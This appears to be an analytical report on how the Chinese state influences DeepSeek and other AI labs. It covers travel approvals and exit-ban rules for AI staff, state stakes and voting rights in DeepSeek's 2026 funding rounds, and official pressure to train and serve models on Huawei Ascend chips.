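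China has long applied such limits to people who work for the state or on sensitive research. State-owned enterprises hold the passports of their senior executives and of Party officials, and the government restricts travel by nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, describes the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private companies as new.

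The way officials choose people is also new. Bloomberg's sources said that the authorities were adding people to a list according to their importance to the country, rather than just their rank or employer. A junior researcher with rare knowledge could therefore need approval while a senior manager at the same company did not. Officials have not published any criteria for the list, and there is no known procedure for getting off it.

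The Next Web, covering the same story, wrote that employers across the industry were asking top researchers to surrender their passports. But Bloomberg's text in ThePrint mentions passports only at state-owned enterprises, and describes official approval for travel at private firms. The evidence that private companies other than DeepSeek were collecting passports is therefore weaker than the evidence for the approval list.

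The Next Web suggested that the limits could reach several thousand researchers, but this is also uncertain. Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear how widely the limits would apply, or to which jobs.

### New exit rules and limits on families

China then published a regulation on exit and entry, signed by Premier Li Qiang. Xinhua released it on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. One clause of Article 4 lets the commerce ministry or another central department bar citizens from leaving if they break rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to the official text in Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026).

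The clause gives officials broad discretion. They need no court ruling, and the list of rules a person might break is open-ended. Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), includes the phrase "or other regulations". Bans for other offences in the same article last six months to three years, but a ban under the technology clause has no stated limit.

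Article 6 requires officials who impose a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it. They may withhold this information if disclosing it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. The justice ministry, the police ministry and the immigration agency presented the duty to give reasons as a safeguard for travellers in Xinhua's *三部门负责人就《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》答记者问* (2026), a set of official answers to questions. They did not mention the exception, which is the part most likely to matter to an AI researcher. They explained the technology clause by saying that some people had left China in breach of the rules and illegally transferred technology abroad.

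Commentators disagreed about how broadly the regulation applies. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control compliance, argued that Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for exit bans such as the one on the chief executive of Manus, an AI company that Meta tried to buy. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) reads the article as covering threats to national security in general, even without a breach of export law. An unnamed professor at China's police university gave a narrower reading in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), saying that officials must find both a breach of the rules and a possible danger to security.

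The professor's reading fits the wording of the technology clause better, but the clause could still be broad in practice because officials decide what counts as a breach and a danger. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). He added that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only once there are cases.

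The regulation does not require AI researchers to seek approval before they travel, so it is not the published version of the approval list. Article 4 covers people who have broken a rule, whereas the list covers people whose work is important. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, nevertheless describes the regulation as the legal source for the later restrictions on AI staff. The right to written reasons belongs to people under a formal exit ban, and it is doubtful whether it helps a researcher whose application goes unanswered or whose employer keeps the passport.

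The government has said little about the list itself. China's industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment in May. In September the immigration agency told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the new regulation would not restrict ordinary citizens' tourism, study or business trips. The agency was responding to foreign coverage of the regulation, and neither confirmed nor denied that some AI staff need permission.

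The police-university professor also pointed out that other countries restrict travel for security reasons. The US State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security, and Australia has a similar power. These powers are comparable to Article 4, which also depends on what a person has done or may do, but not to a list of people whom officials select for their value to the country.

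On 28 September, two weeks after the regulation took effect, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval, even for short trips, according to a Chinese-language summary, 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). The family rule was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone on the list. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had told several specialists about the rule, according to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The authorities planned to add more people over time.

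Limits on relatives also had a precedent. According to 吳, older restrictions on key university researchers, nuclear scientists and state-company executives sometimes covered their relatives. 吳 says the official aim is to keep information from leaking through relatives, but also mentions speculation that the authorities want to stop whole families from fleeing. No official has said so, but the measure would have that effect. A researcher on an approved trip is much more likely to come home if a spouse and children are still in China.

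### The costs to recruitment and collaboration

Travel limits make a job at a leading Chinese lab less attractive, especially to people who want an international career. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, as Nusca reported. Officials add people to the list once they have become important, so ambitious young engineers have a reason to leave before that happens. Bloomberg wrote in May that the policy might push some engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers.

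Holding researchers' passports makes it harder for foreign companies to hire them, which gives a lab's executives a reason to cooperate with the policy or even to start it themselves. But it does not stop other Chinese labs from hiring the same people.

The travel limits may also hurt research collaboration. Papers and open weights can still cross borders, but researchers who cannot travel lose informal conversation about which methods work, which ideas failed and why. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research institute RSIS, called this "the tacit layer" in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) and said that it is the part that stops moving. Li expected elite researchers and founders to keep moving across borders while students and mid-career engineers found it harder. China's approval list could have the opposite effect because it restricts the elite first.

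Nobody appears to have measured any of these harms. Measuring them would be difficult because other barriers were growing at the same time. Migration of AI talent to the United States had already fallen by 89% since 2017, according to The Next Web, so a further drop would not show that the passport rules had caused it.

### A penalty on success or a policy for the sector

The travel limits on DeepSeek staff look like a direct result of the company's success, because they followed the release of R1 within about two months. No similar limits were reported at any other Chinese lab at the time. However, reporters were paying far more attention to DeepSeek than to its rivals, so they could easily have missed quieter limits elsewhere.

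The evidence fits a policy for the whole sector at least as well as one aimed at DeepSeek. Beijing had stopped another founder's trip to the United States in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. The February 2025 travel advice went to robotics executives as well as AI researchers, in at least three parts of the country. This suggests that officials were already worried about knowledge leaving China, and that R1 made them more worried about DeepSeek in particular.

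Alibaba's appearance in the 2026 report is consistent with either a policy for the whole sector or a penalty on success, since its Qwen models are among China's best. Evidence about weaker labs would be much more useful. If their researchers also need approval, success at the frontier can't be the main reason. Bloomberg named only Alibaba and DeepSeek, as examples.

The chip executives in the September report are better evidence. China's chip industry is still trying to catch up with foreign competitors, so reaching the frontier can hardly be the reason its executives are on the list. Their inclusion fits rivalry with the United States, in which officials guard any technology they consider strategic. Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026) similarly linked the exit regulation to competition with America in AI and other emerging technologies.

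A general tightening of control over private business explains the pattern less well, because the approval list singles out people in strategic technologies and there is no sign of similar limits on founders in industries such as food or property. The state is treating some private employees more like its own nuclear scientists, which is a different policy from the campaign against Ant and Alibaba.

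Success probably still affects who is on the list. Rivalry explains why officials want to restrict travel in AI at all, but they reportedly choose individuals by their importance, and the people behind a leading model are obvious candidates. If a lab does well, more of its staff will probably need permission to travel. The reports describe officials restricting travel, but none describes an official using a travel permit to tell a researcher what to build.

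## State money and voting rights in DeepSeek

In early 2025, provincial officials in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, were screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person, according to two people who spoke to The Information. The screening criteria are unknown. The two sources are not among the three people who described the travel limits.

Screening let officials keep out unwelcome investors, but it could not make Liang Wenfeng accept money, and at the time he wanted none. Alibaba and Chinese state funds had expressed interest in February 2025, according to *Alibaba, Chinese state funds interested in investing in DeepSeek, The Information reports* (Varghese, 2025). Tencent had also tried to invest, according to GZERO Media. *Investors Want a Piece of DeepSeek. Its Founder Says Not Now* (Feng and Huang, 2025) reported that Liang told prospective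 investors he wanted to keep the spirit of a science project. The first state fund got its shares 16 months later, at the same time as Tencent. If officials wanted a state shareholder in DeepSeek in 2025, they did not push very hard for one.

By 2026 Liang had reasons to change his mind about outside investment. High-Flyer could still pay for years of research, but rivals were luring away DeepSeek's researchers with stock options, according to Gordon's *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (2026). The financial news service Zhitong reported that some had left for ByteDance and Xiaomi (*传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO*, 2026). An outside valuation makes employees' shares easier to price, which helps a company compete with such offers. DeepSeek also reportedly made its first outside investors promise not to recruit its staff or encourage them to start competing companies (GMT Eight,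 *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise*, 2026). This partly supports the idea that labs accept outside influence because they need help, but DeepSeek seems at first to have needed help keeping its staff as much as it needed money.

### The first round, June 2026

In May 2026 the state appeared set to lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Fortune named the lead investor as the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which finances China's largest chipmakers. Fortune wrote that the "check came from the Chinese government", although the round had not yet closed.

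Liang was the largest investor when the funding round closed in June. He put in around 20 billion yuan of his own money, out of a total of about 50 billion ($7.4 billion), according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026), which corrected the earlier reports about the Big Fund. Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The state investor was a different fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund). *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (金融界, 2026) put its contribution at about 980 million yuan, which was only 2% of the round.

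The national AI fund got much better terms than the other outside investors. The others had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights, and leave it there for five years. The fund invested directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-in, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. These terms come from The Information, which cited two people with direct knowledge of the deal. China's company register supports part of their account. It lists the fund as a direct shareholder and the commercial investors only as partners in the partnership, but it does not record the voting terms or the lock-in.

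News outlets disagree about DeepSeek's valuation in the round. Liu gives about 330 billion yuan, Zhitong more than 350 billion and Jiang about 400 billion. An article that Sinocism (2026) translated puts the value at 367.5 billion before the new money, which implies nearly 420 billion after it.

The register provides a check on DeepSeek's valuation. In July it showed the national AI fund with about 0.28% of the company and the commercial investors' partnership with 8.52%, according to *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026) in the STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial paper. If the fund paid 980 million yuan for its stake, the whole company was worth about 350 billion yuan. The commercial investors' 30 billion yuan for 8.52% implies almost the same value, 352 billion. At a valuation of 400 billion, the fund's money would have bought less than 0.25%.

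Liang's own 20 billion is harder to trace. DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum used to calculate each shareholder's percentage, rose from 15 million to 16.4 million yuan in July. The partnership and the national AI fund account for the whole increase, so Liang received no new shares in that filing. In April, he had subscribed for 5 million yuan of new capital, raising his direct stake from 1% to 34%, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake*. The 20 billion may have been payment for those shares. If so, he paid about a fifth of the outsiders' price per share.

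### The second round, October 2026

DeepSeek began another funding round in July, initially seeking 50 billion yuan but raising about 105.5 billion ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. It doubled its target because of the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and fears of an AI bubble, according to unnamed people cited by The Information and summarised by the Chinese outlet Caiwen in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). State investors supplied about 27% of this round, far more than in June.

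DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms, but the register shows who invested. A new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, owns 17.3% of DeepSeek and has 31 outside partners. Tencent and funds linked to CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the partnership's capital, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The next largest contributors were China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company, and an entity under the state-backed broker Citic Securities, with about 7.7% each. China Telecom, also state-owned, has a smaller share.

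These state companies reportedly have no vote in DeepSeek. 郭 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the second round kept voting rights separate from investment, as the first had. Consistent with this, the register names Hangzhou Chengce, of which Liang owns 99%, as the partner that runs Hangzhou Chengyan. Chengce holds only 0.0001% of the partnership's capital, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). Chengce also runs the partnership from the first round.

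| | Commercial investors, first round | National AI fund, both rounds | State companies, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they hold their stake | Through a partnership that Liang's company runs | Directly | Through a partnership that Liang's company runs |
| Votes in DeepSeek | None | Yes | None |
| Lock-in | Five years, unless DeepSeek lists earlier | None in the first round; unknown for the second | Unknown |

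The amount a state investor put in did not determine whether it got voting rights in DeepSeek. China Mobile put in about 8 billion yuan, judging by its share of the partnership, but got no voting rights, while the national AI fund got them with about 2 billion over both rounds.

DeepSeek also had strong bargaining power. It vetted the investors and turned down at least one that several fund managers wanted to bring in, according to the STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). Some investors asked for better terms but were mostly told there was no room to negotiate, and they received little information about the company. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure. Zhejiang officials had screened DeepSeek's potential investors in 2025, but it is unclear whether officials also had to approve the investors the company chose a year later.

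### How much of DeepSeek the state owns

China Mobile owns 7.65% of a partnership that owns 17.27% of DeepSeek, so its indirect stake in the company is about 1.3% (7.65% × 17.27%). The other state-linked partners' stakes can be calculated the same way. The national AI fund's direct stake comes from the register, according to *梁文锋股权被稀释！* (2026), an article on the portal China.com.

| Investor | Share of the second-round partnership | Share of DeepSeek |
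|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Citic Securities entity | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Fund linked to China Life, a state insurer | 4.78% | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% |
| Two entities linked to CICC, a state-backed investment bank | 1.91% | 0.33% |
| National AI fund | None; it holds shares directly | 0.39% |
| Total | 24.87% | 4.69% |

Together these investors supplied about 26% of the second round's money, close to the 27% that The Information reported. A fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC, which has state shareholders, could account for the difference. Counting that fund would raise the total stake to about 5%.

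The national AI fund's 0.39% stake already accounts for dilution. The new shares DeepSeek issued in the second round make up 17.4% of the enlarged company, so every earlier stake shrank by 17.4%, and the fund's fell from 0.28% to 0.23%. The fund then bought another 0.16%. It paid about as much as it had for its first stake but got much less, because DeepSeek's valuation had risen so much.

The second round's valuation is also slightly uncertain. The usual figure is 615.5 billion yuan. But if Tencent paid the reported 10 billion yuan for 9.57% of the partnership, the partnership raised about 104.5 billion in all, and its 17.27% stake in DeepSeek implies a valuation of about 605 billion. The difference does not affect the percentages in the table, which come from the register.

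The 4.7% total is an estimate and could be too high or too low. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life, CICC and Citic Securities are all listed companies with private shareholders, so part of their stake does not belong to the state. But private funds can also contain state money. The venture firm Monolith raised its DeepSeek fund partly from 13 listed companies, including a tea-shop chain and a mining group. Zhitong had also named the city of Hefei's state investors as likely participants, and they may have invested through a fund with another name.

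According to Caiwen's summary, state investors supplied about 19% of the money DeepSeek raised in the two rounds. Their ownership stake is much smaller, because most of the company still belongs to the people who owned it before the rounds.

### What the votes are worth

DeepSeek is a limited liability company. Under China's Company Law, shareholders in such a company vote in proportion to their capital unless its charter says otherwise. Ordinary decisions need more than half the votes. Charter amendments, capital changes, mergers and dissolution need two thirds, so a shareholder with more than one third can block them. This is why DIGITIMES called Liang's 34% in April a veto stake.

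New shares have since diluted that stake to 25.6%, which is too small to block anything by itself. But Liang's company also casts the votes of the two investor partnerships, which own another 24.3%. That brings him to 49.9%, well above the blocking threshold and just short of a majority.

DeepSeek's largest shareholder, with 49.7%, is a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en. Its stake matches the 9.9 million yuan of registered capital that Liang did not hold directly in April, so he and High-Flyer appear to have owned DeepSeek through it before any outsider invested. The technology site ITHome estimates in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) that Liang owns about 67.4% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. That would require him to own roughly 84% of Ningbo Cheng'en, so he almost certainly controls it. If he does, he controls 99.6% of the votes in DeepSeek, and the national AI fund has the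 other 0.4%.

The fund's 0.4% is too small to pass or block anything, or to call a special meeting of shareholders, which takes a tenth of the votes. But Chinese law gives even the smallest shareholder in a limited liability company some rights. The fund can read the minutes of shareholder meetings, the board's decisions and the financial reports, and it can ask to inspect the account books. It can also ask a court to cancel a decision that breaks the law or the charter. Tencent and China Mobile lack these rights in DeepSeek because they are members of the partnership, and the partnership is the shareholder. A state fund that wants to know what a secretive lab is doing may value this information much more than its vote.

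A charter or shareholder agreement can give a small investor far stronger rights than the law does, as ByteDance's golden share did. DeepSeek has published neither document. There are no reports that the national AI fund has a board seat or a veto, but such rights need not appear in the register, so their absence from it is weak evidence that they don't exist.

### A privileged seat or a stronger founder

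The state may have bought a privileged position at DeepSeek, and the terms of the first round are good evidence that it did. Tencent invested ten times as much as the national AI fund but accepted a five-year lock-in and no voting rights, while the fund got voting rights and could exit at any time. Liang had more willing investors than he needed, so he is very unlikely to have made the exception for the fund's 980 million yuan. He probably wanted official goodwill, or thought it unwise to offer a central government fund the same terms as Tencent.

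The national AI fund may have taken a direct stake instead of joining Liang's partnership because of its own compliance rules, more than because of a plan to influence DeepSeek. At least one state investor had rules against joining a partnership like Liang's, and the fund may have similar ones. Not all state investors have such rules, since China Mobile and China Telecom joined the partnership.

The other reading, that the deals secure Liang's control, has much stronger support. He raised more than 130 billion yuan from other people and gave up almost no votes, mainly because the partnerships give him the votes that would normally come with the outsiders' shares. Each new investor therefore dilutes his ownership without weakening his control. Jiang attributes Liang's control to his decision to lead the first round with his own money, but Liang would hold nearly all the votes even if he had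 invested nothing in June.

Liang's stated aims did not change when he took the money. He told investors in May that DeepSeek wanted only to do whatever would make its models more intelligent, according to Jiang's source. The goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities. He also pledged to keep releasing open-source models, and his managers said research would come before short-term profit, according to Fortune (2026). These were promises to investors before the state had a stake. A better test of the state's influence would be whether DeepSeek later retreats from open release or puts new emphasis on projects that suit the government.

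Both readings can be true, because the fund's privileges barely limit Liang. DeepSeek has moved up to ownership on the scale of state influence, and the state has gained access to information, but the share structure gives it no power to decide what the lab builds. Officials were already restricting the company before any state body owned part of it. Zhejiang was screening investors, and government agencies were deciding whether some of DeepSeek's staff could travel.

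### What a stock-market listing would change

DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. It could file its application at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, and Gordon writes that trading could begin as early as the second quarter of 2027. In September 2026, Citic Securities was already examining the company's books as its likely adviser, although the two had not signed a formal agreement. The broker therefore has a stake in the company it would help list.

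A listing would end the first-round investors' lock-in early, according to Caiwen's summary. Stock-market rules would then limit when they could sell. The listing would also dilute all existing shareholders again. If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, the state-linked total would fall from 4.7% to about 4.2%, unless state investors bought some of the new shares.

The national AI fund could also lose some of its legal rights if DeepSeek lists, because DeepSeek would first have to become a joint-stock company. The Company Law sets higher shareholding thresholds for these companies. Shareholders need 1% of the shares to put a proposal to a shareholder meeting, and 3%, held for at least 180 days, to inspect the account books. The fund has less than 0.5%, so to do either it would have to combine its stake with those of other shareholders or rely on special terms in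 the charter.

A Shanghai listing would give the state another source of influence, because the exchange and the securities regulator must approve it. Liang would have a reason not to offend officials, who could delay the decision while his investors waited. Gordon notes that "national champions" tend to list on the mainland first, while large internet companies prefer Hong Kong. But a Hong Kong listing also needs the mainland regulator's permission, which may be hard to get for a company working on a strategic technology, so Shanghai may simply have been the easier choice.

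A listing would also produce much better evidence, because a prospectus has to identify who controls the company and describe any special voting arrangements. It should therefore show whether the national AI fund has rights beyond its 0.4% of the votes.

### State money in other labs

State investment in Chinese AI was common long before DeepSeek accepted any. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to data from the research firm PitchBook that Fortune cited in May. The same article lists Moonshot's $700 million round in January 2026 and a $717 million round at StepFun, another developer of large models, among those with state-backed money at their core. It gives no breakdown by investor, so it is impossible to say whether the state owns more of either company than of DeepSeek.

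Fortune also says the government has identified such companies as national champions. This is only loosely true, because neither Moonshot nor StepFun was on the science ministry's list of 15.

By comparison, DeepSeek looks late to take state capital. Labs' need for money explains this much better than their success at the frontier does. DeepSeek held out until 2026 because it had a rich parent company, while labs without one had already taken the money. If success were the main reason labs had state shareholders, DeepSeek should have had them soon after R1, and less successful labs should have had few. The need is also likely to grow, because Washington and Beijing both limit American investment in Chinese AI, which leaves labs more dependent on domestic investors, many of them linked to the state.

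## Official pressure to use Huawei chips

Officials may have had more influence over DeepSeek's choice of chips than the national AI fund gained from its small stake. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), the Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing three people, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's after R1 came out. Deciding which chips DeepSeek used would count as state direction, but encouragement is weaker, and American export controls were pushing the company the same way.

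### The attempt to train R2

DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei engineers helped on site, but the team could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek postponed R2 and went back to Nvidia chips for training, but kept Huawei's chips for inference (running a finished model).

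Two months earlier, The Information had instead attributed the delay to American limits on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, according to TechNode's (2025) summary of its report. Liang Wenfeng was also dissatisfied with R2's performance. A third account, dig.watch's *DeepSeek delays next AI model amid Huawei chip challenges*, attributes the delay to the Ascend chips but also mentions data labelling. These explanations are compatible, so the failed run was probably only part of the reason R2 was late.

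It is also unclear whether DeepSeek tried Ascend because officials advised it to. The attempt came after the advice, but DeepSeek could not buy enough H20s, so it had its own reason to test another supplier. But it had reportedly used 50,000 Nvidia processors for R1, and it still had enough of them to train on when Ascend failed. It therefore did not urgently need another supplier, which makes it more likely that the advice played some part. The accounts all describe encouragement, and none mentions an order or a threat.

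### Why training is harder to move than inference

Inference is fairly easy to move to another make of chip because the model's parameters stay fixed and a small group of chips can answer one set of users without waiting for the rest of the data centre. If a chip fails, a few users wait a little longer.

Training uses thousands of chips together in a single calculation. The chips work on different pieces of text or hold different parts of the model, and they must exchange results before the next step can begin. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical paper on the models that DeepSeek released in April 2026, reports that the larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in batches of at most 94.4 million. This required at least about 350,000 successive updates to the parameters, and a slow connection can delay all the chips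 during each update.

The paper also works out how fast the links between chips must be. Each layer of V4 contains hundreds of small networks, called experts, and sends every token to a few of them, often on other chips. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro performs 6*hd* arithmetic operations and moves 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the width of the model's layers and *d* is the width of an expert, 3,072. That is 2*d*, or 6,144, operations per byte. If a chip performs no more than 6,144 operations in the time its links take to move one byte, the data can travel while the chip is calculating, so communication adds no time. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second would therefore need links of about 163 gigabytes a second. With slower links, it would sit idle for part of each step. Training adds more traffic because the chips must also share the corrections to the parameters.

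Long training runs also have to stay stable. V4's training error jumped suddenly at times, and the jumps came back even after DeepSeek's engineers returned to an earlier saved version. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and controlled them with two techniques, although they could not fully explain why these worked. On an unfamiliar chip, faulty hardware or new software could also cause such a jump, so finding the cause would take longer.

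Software is another obstacle. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, whereas Huawei has its own equivalent, CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, reports that a widely used program for serving models needs a separate Huawei version, with substantial parts rewritten. That version supports only some of the original's features, which vary by release. These problems arise even in inference, and a lab that wants to train on Ascend must also move the code that calculates corrections to the model's parameters and applies them.

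Huawei made some progress on training in 2026. According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team post-trained V4-Pro in June on a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from its main body of text. This run was a real test of the chips because the team changed all the parameters, but post-training takes much less computing than training from scratch. Feng (2026) noted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole.

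### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Chinese officials also warned AI companies in August 2025 to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip over security and quality concerns, days before the story about R2's delay appeared, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). American limits had made the chip scarce two months earlier, so both governments were now discouraging its sale.

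In 2026, it was unclear whether Chinese companies could buy the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip. Washington had agreed to license sales in return for a 25% tariff. In January, Reuters reported that China's industry and commerce ministries had approved purchases by DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, on conditions that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, was still deciding. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy more than 400,000 chips between them, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. Nvidia's chief executive said he had heard nothing of the approvals and believed China was still finalising the licence. Trivium China's *Did Beijing just approve H200 imports for DeepSeek?* (2026) also questioned whether the approval was real.

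In July, Chinese officials again told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be able to buy some Nvidia H200s, this time possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many it wanted and why. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of computing power for training but still aimed for self-sufficiency.

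By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

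These unused chips are the best evidence that Beijing was influencing the labs' choice of hardware. Chinese technology companies wanted the H200s, and American rules allowed Nvidia to sell them, so export controls can't explain why the chips stayed in Hong Kong. The figures come from anonymous sources, but they fit well with the small deliveries in August.

Supply from the American side then stopped too. Washington issued new export rules on 16 November, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted. The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive announced that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Renting chips abroad was also becoming harder. Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) said that Nvidia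 had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

### What DeepSeek has published about its chips

DeepSeek was preparing its models for Chinese chips well before V4. *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) reported that V3.1, released in August 2025, used a number format (the way a chip stores each value) that DeepSeek had designed for domestic processors due out soon. Before releasing V4, DeepSeek let Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, test the model, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. Developers normally give the big American chipmakers early access so that a new model runs well on their hardware from the start.

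News outlets disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train the model, but the technical paper does not support this. DeepSeek mentions Ascend there in connection with one technique, which overlaps calculation with communication between chips. It "validated" the technique on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and the technique made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong alternatives. DeepSeek does not name a chipmaker in its account of the main training run.

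Other details in the paper point to Nvidia. The training system builds on the one for V3, which DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips. The engineers checked their code against hand-written CUDA programs, and the version of the overlapping technique they released was for CUDA. This evidence makes Fortune's account doubtful, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Nvidia chips.

The Hangzhou city government's website, in *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), described V4 as "explicitly tuned for domestic chips" and as a symbolic break from Nvidia. The article reports that DeepSeek had adapted V4 for inference on Ascend chips, but does not claim that the company trained it on them.

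The evidence that DeepSeek was moving inference to Huawei chips became much stronger in late 2026. On 30 September DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In December it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend in its own service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Anyone can inspect this code, so the evidence for the move no longer depends on anonymous sources.

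### Liang's plan to train on domestic chips

Liang told investors in 2026 that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarised a November report in the STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources as saying that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The main hardware would be the Ascend 950, and training could take place in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026).

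The plan makes more commercial sense than the 2025 attempt did. DeepSeek's new investors have given it money for computing power, but it can't buy Nvidia chips that neither the US nor the Chinese government will let through. Huawei's chips have also improved. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) estimates that training a model with two trillion parameters would take about 60,000 of the older 910C chips but only 30,000 from the 950 series, about the same number as with Nvidia's H200. This rough estimate is based on computing speed and leaves out the links between chips and the software that make training difficult.

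DeepSeek is also helping to shape the design of Huawei's future chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Nvidia is unlikely to offer it that role. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the relationship as a trade. Huawei needs a frontier lab that can prove its chips work, and DeepSeek needs more computing power than it can buy. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028, but also mention "external and internal pressure" to build a fully Chinese system. That pressure may include official influence, though the trade would be attractive without it.

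### An order or a commercial choice

Several facts would help to separate an order from a business decision.

| Question | An order would look like | A commercial choice would look like | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the lab switch? | While it could still get better Nvidia chips | When Nvidia chips became scarce or too expensive | Mixed in 2025; scarcity in 2026 |
| What happened when it went back to Nvidia? | Officials stopped or punished it | Nothing | DeepSeek went back in 2025, with no reported penalty |
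| What did the import approvals require? | Training on domestic chips | Only limits on the number or use of Nvidia chips | Conditions unpublished |
| Who carried the cost of a failed run? | The lab, with no way to refuse | The lab, or Huawei under a contract | Unknown |

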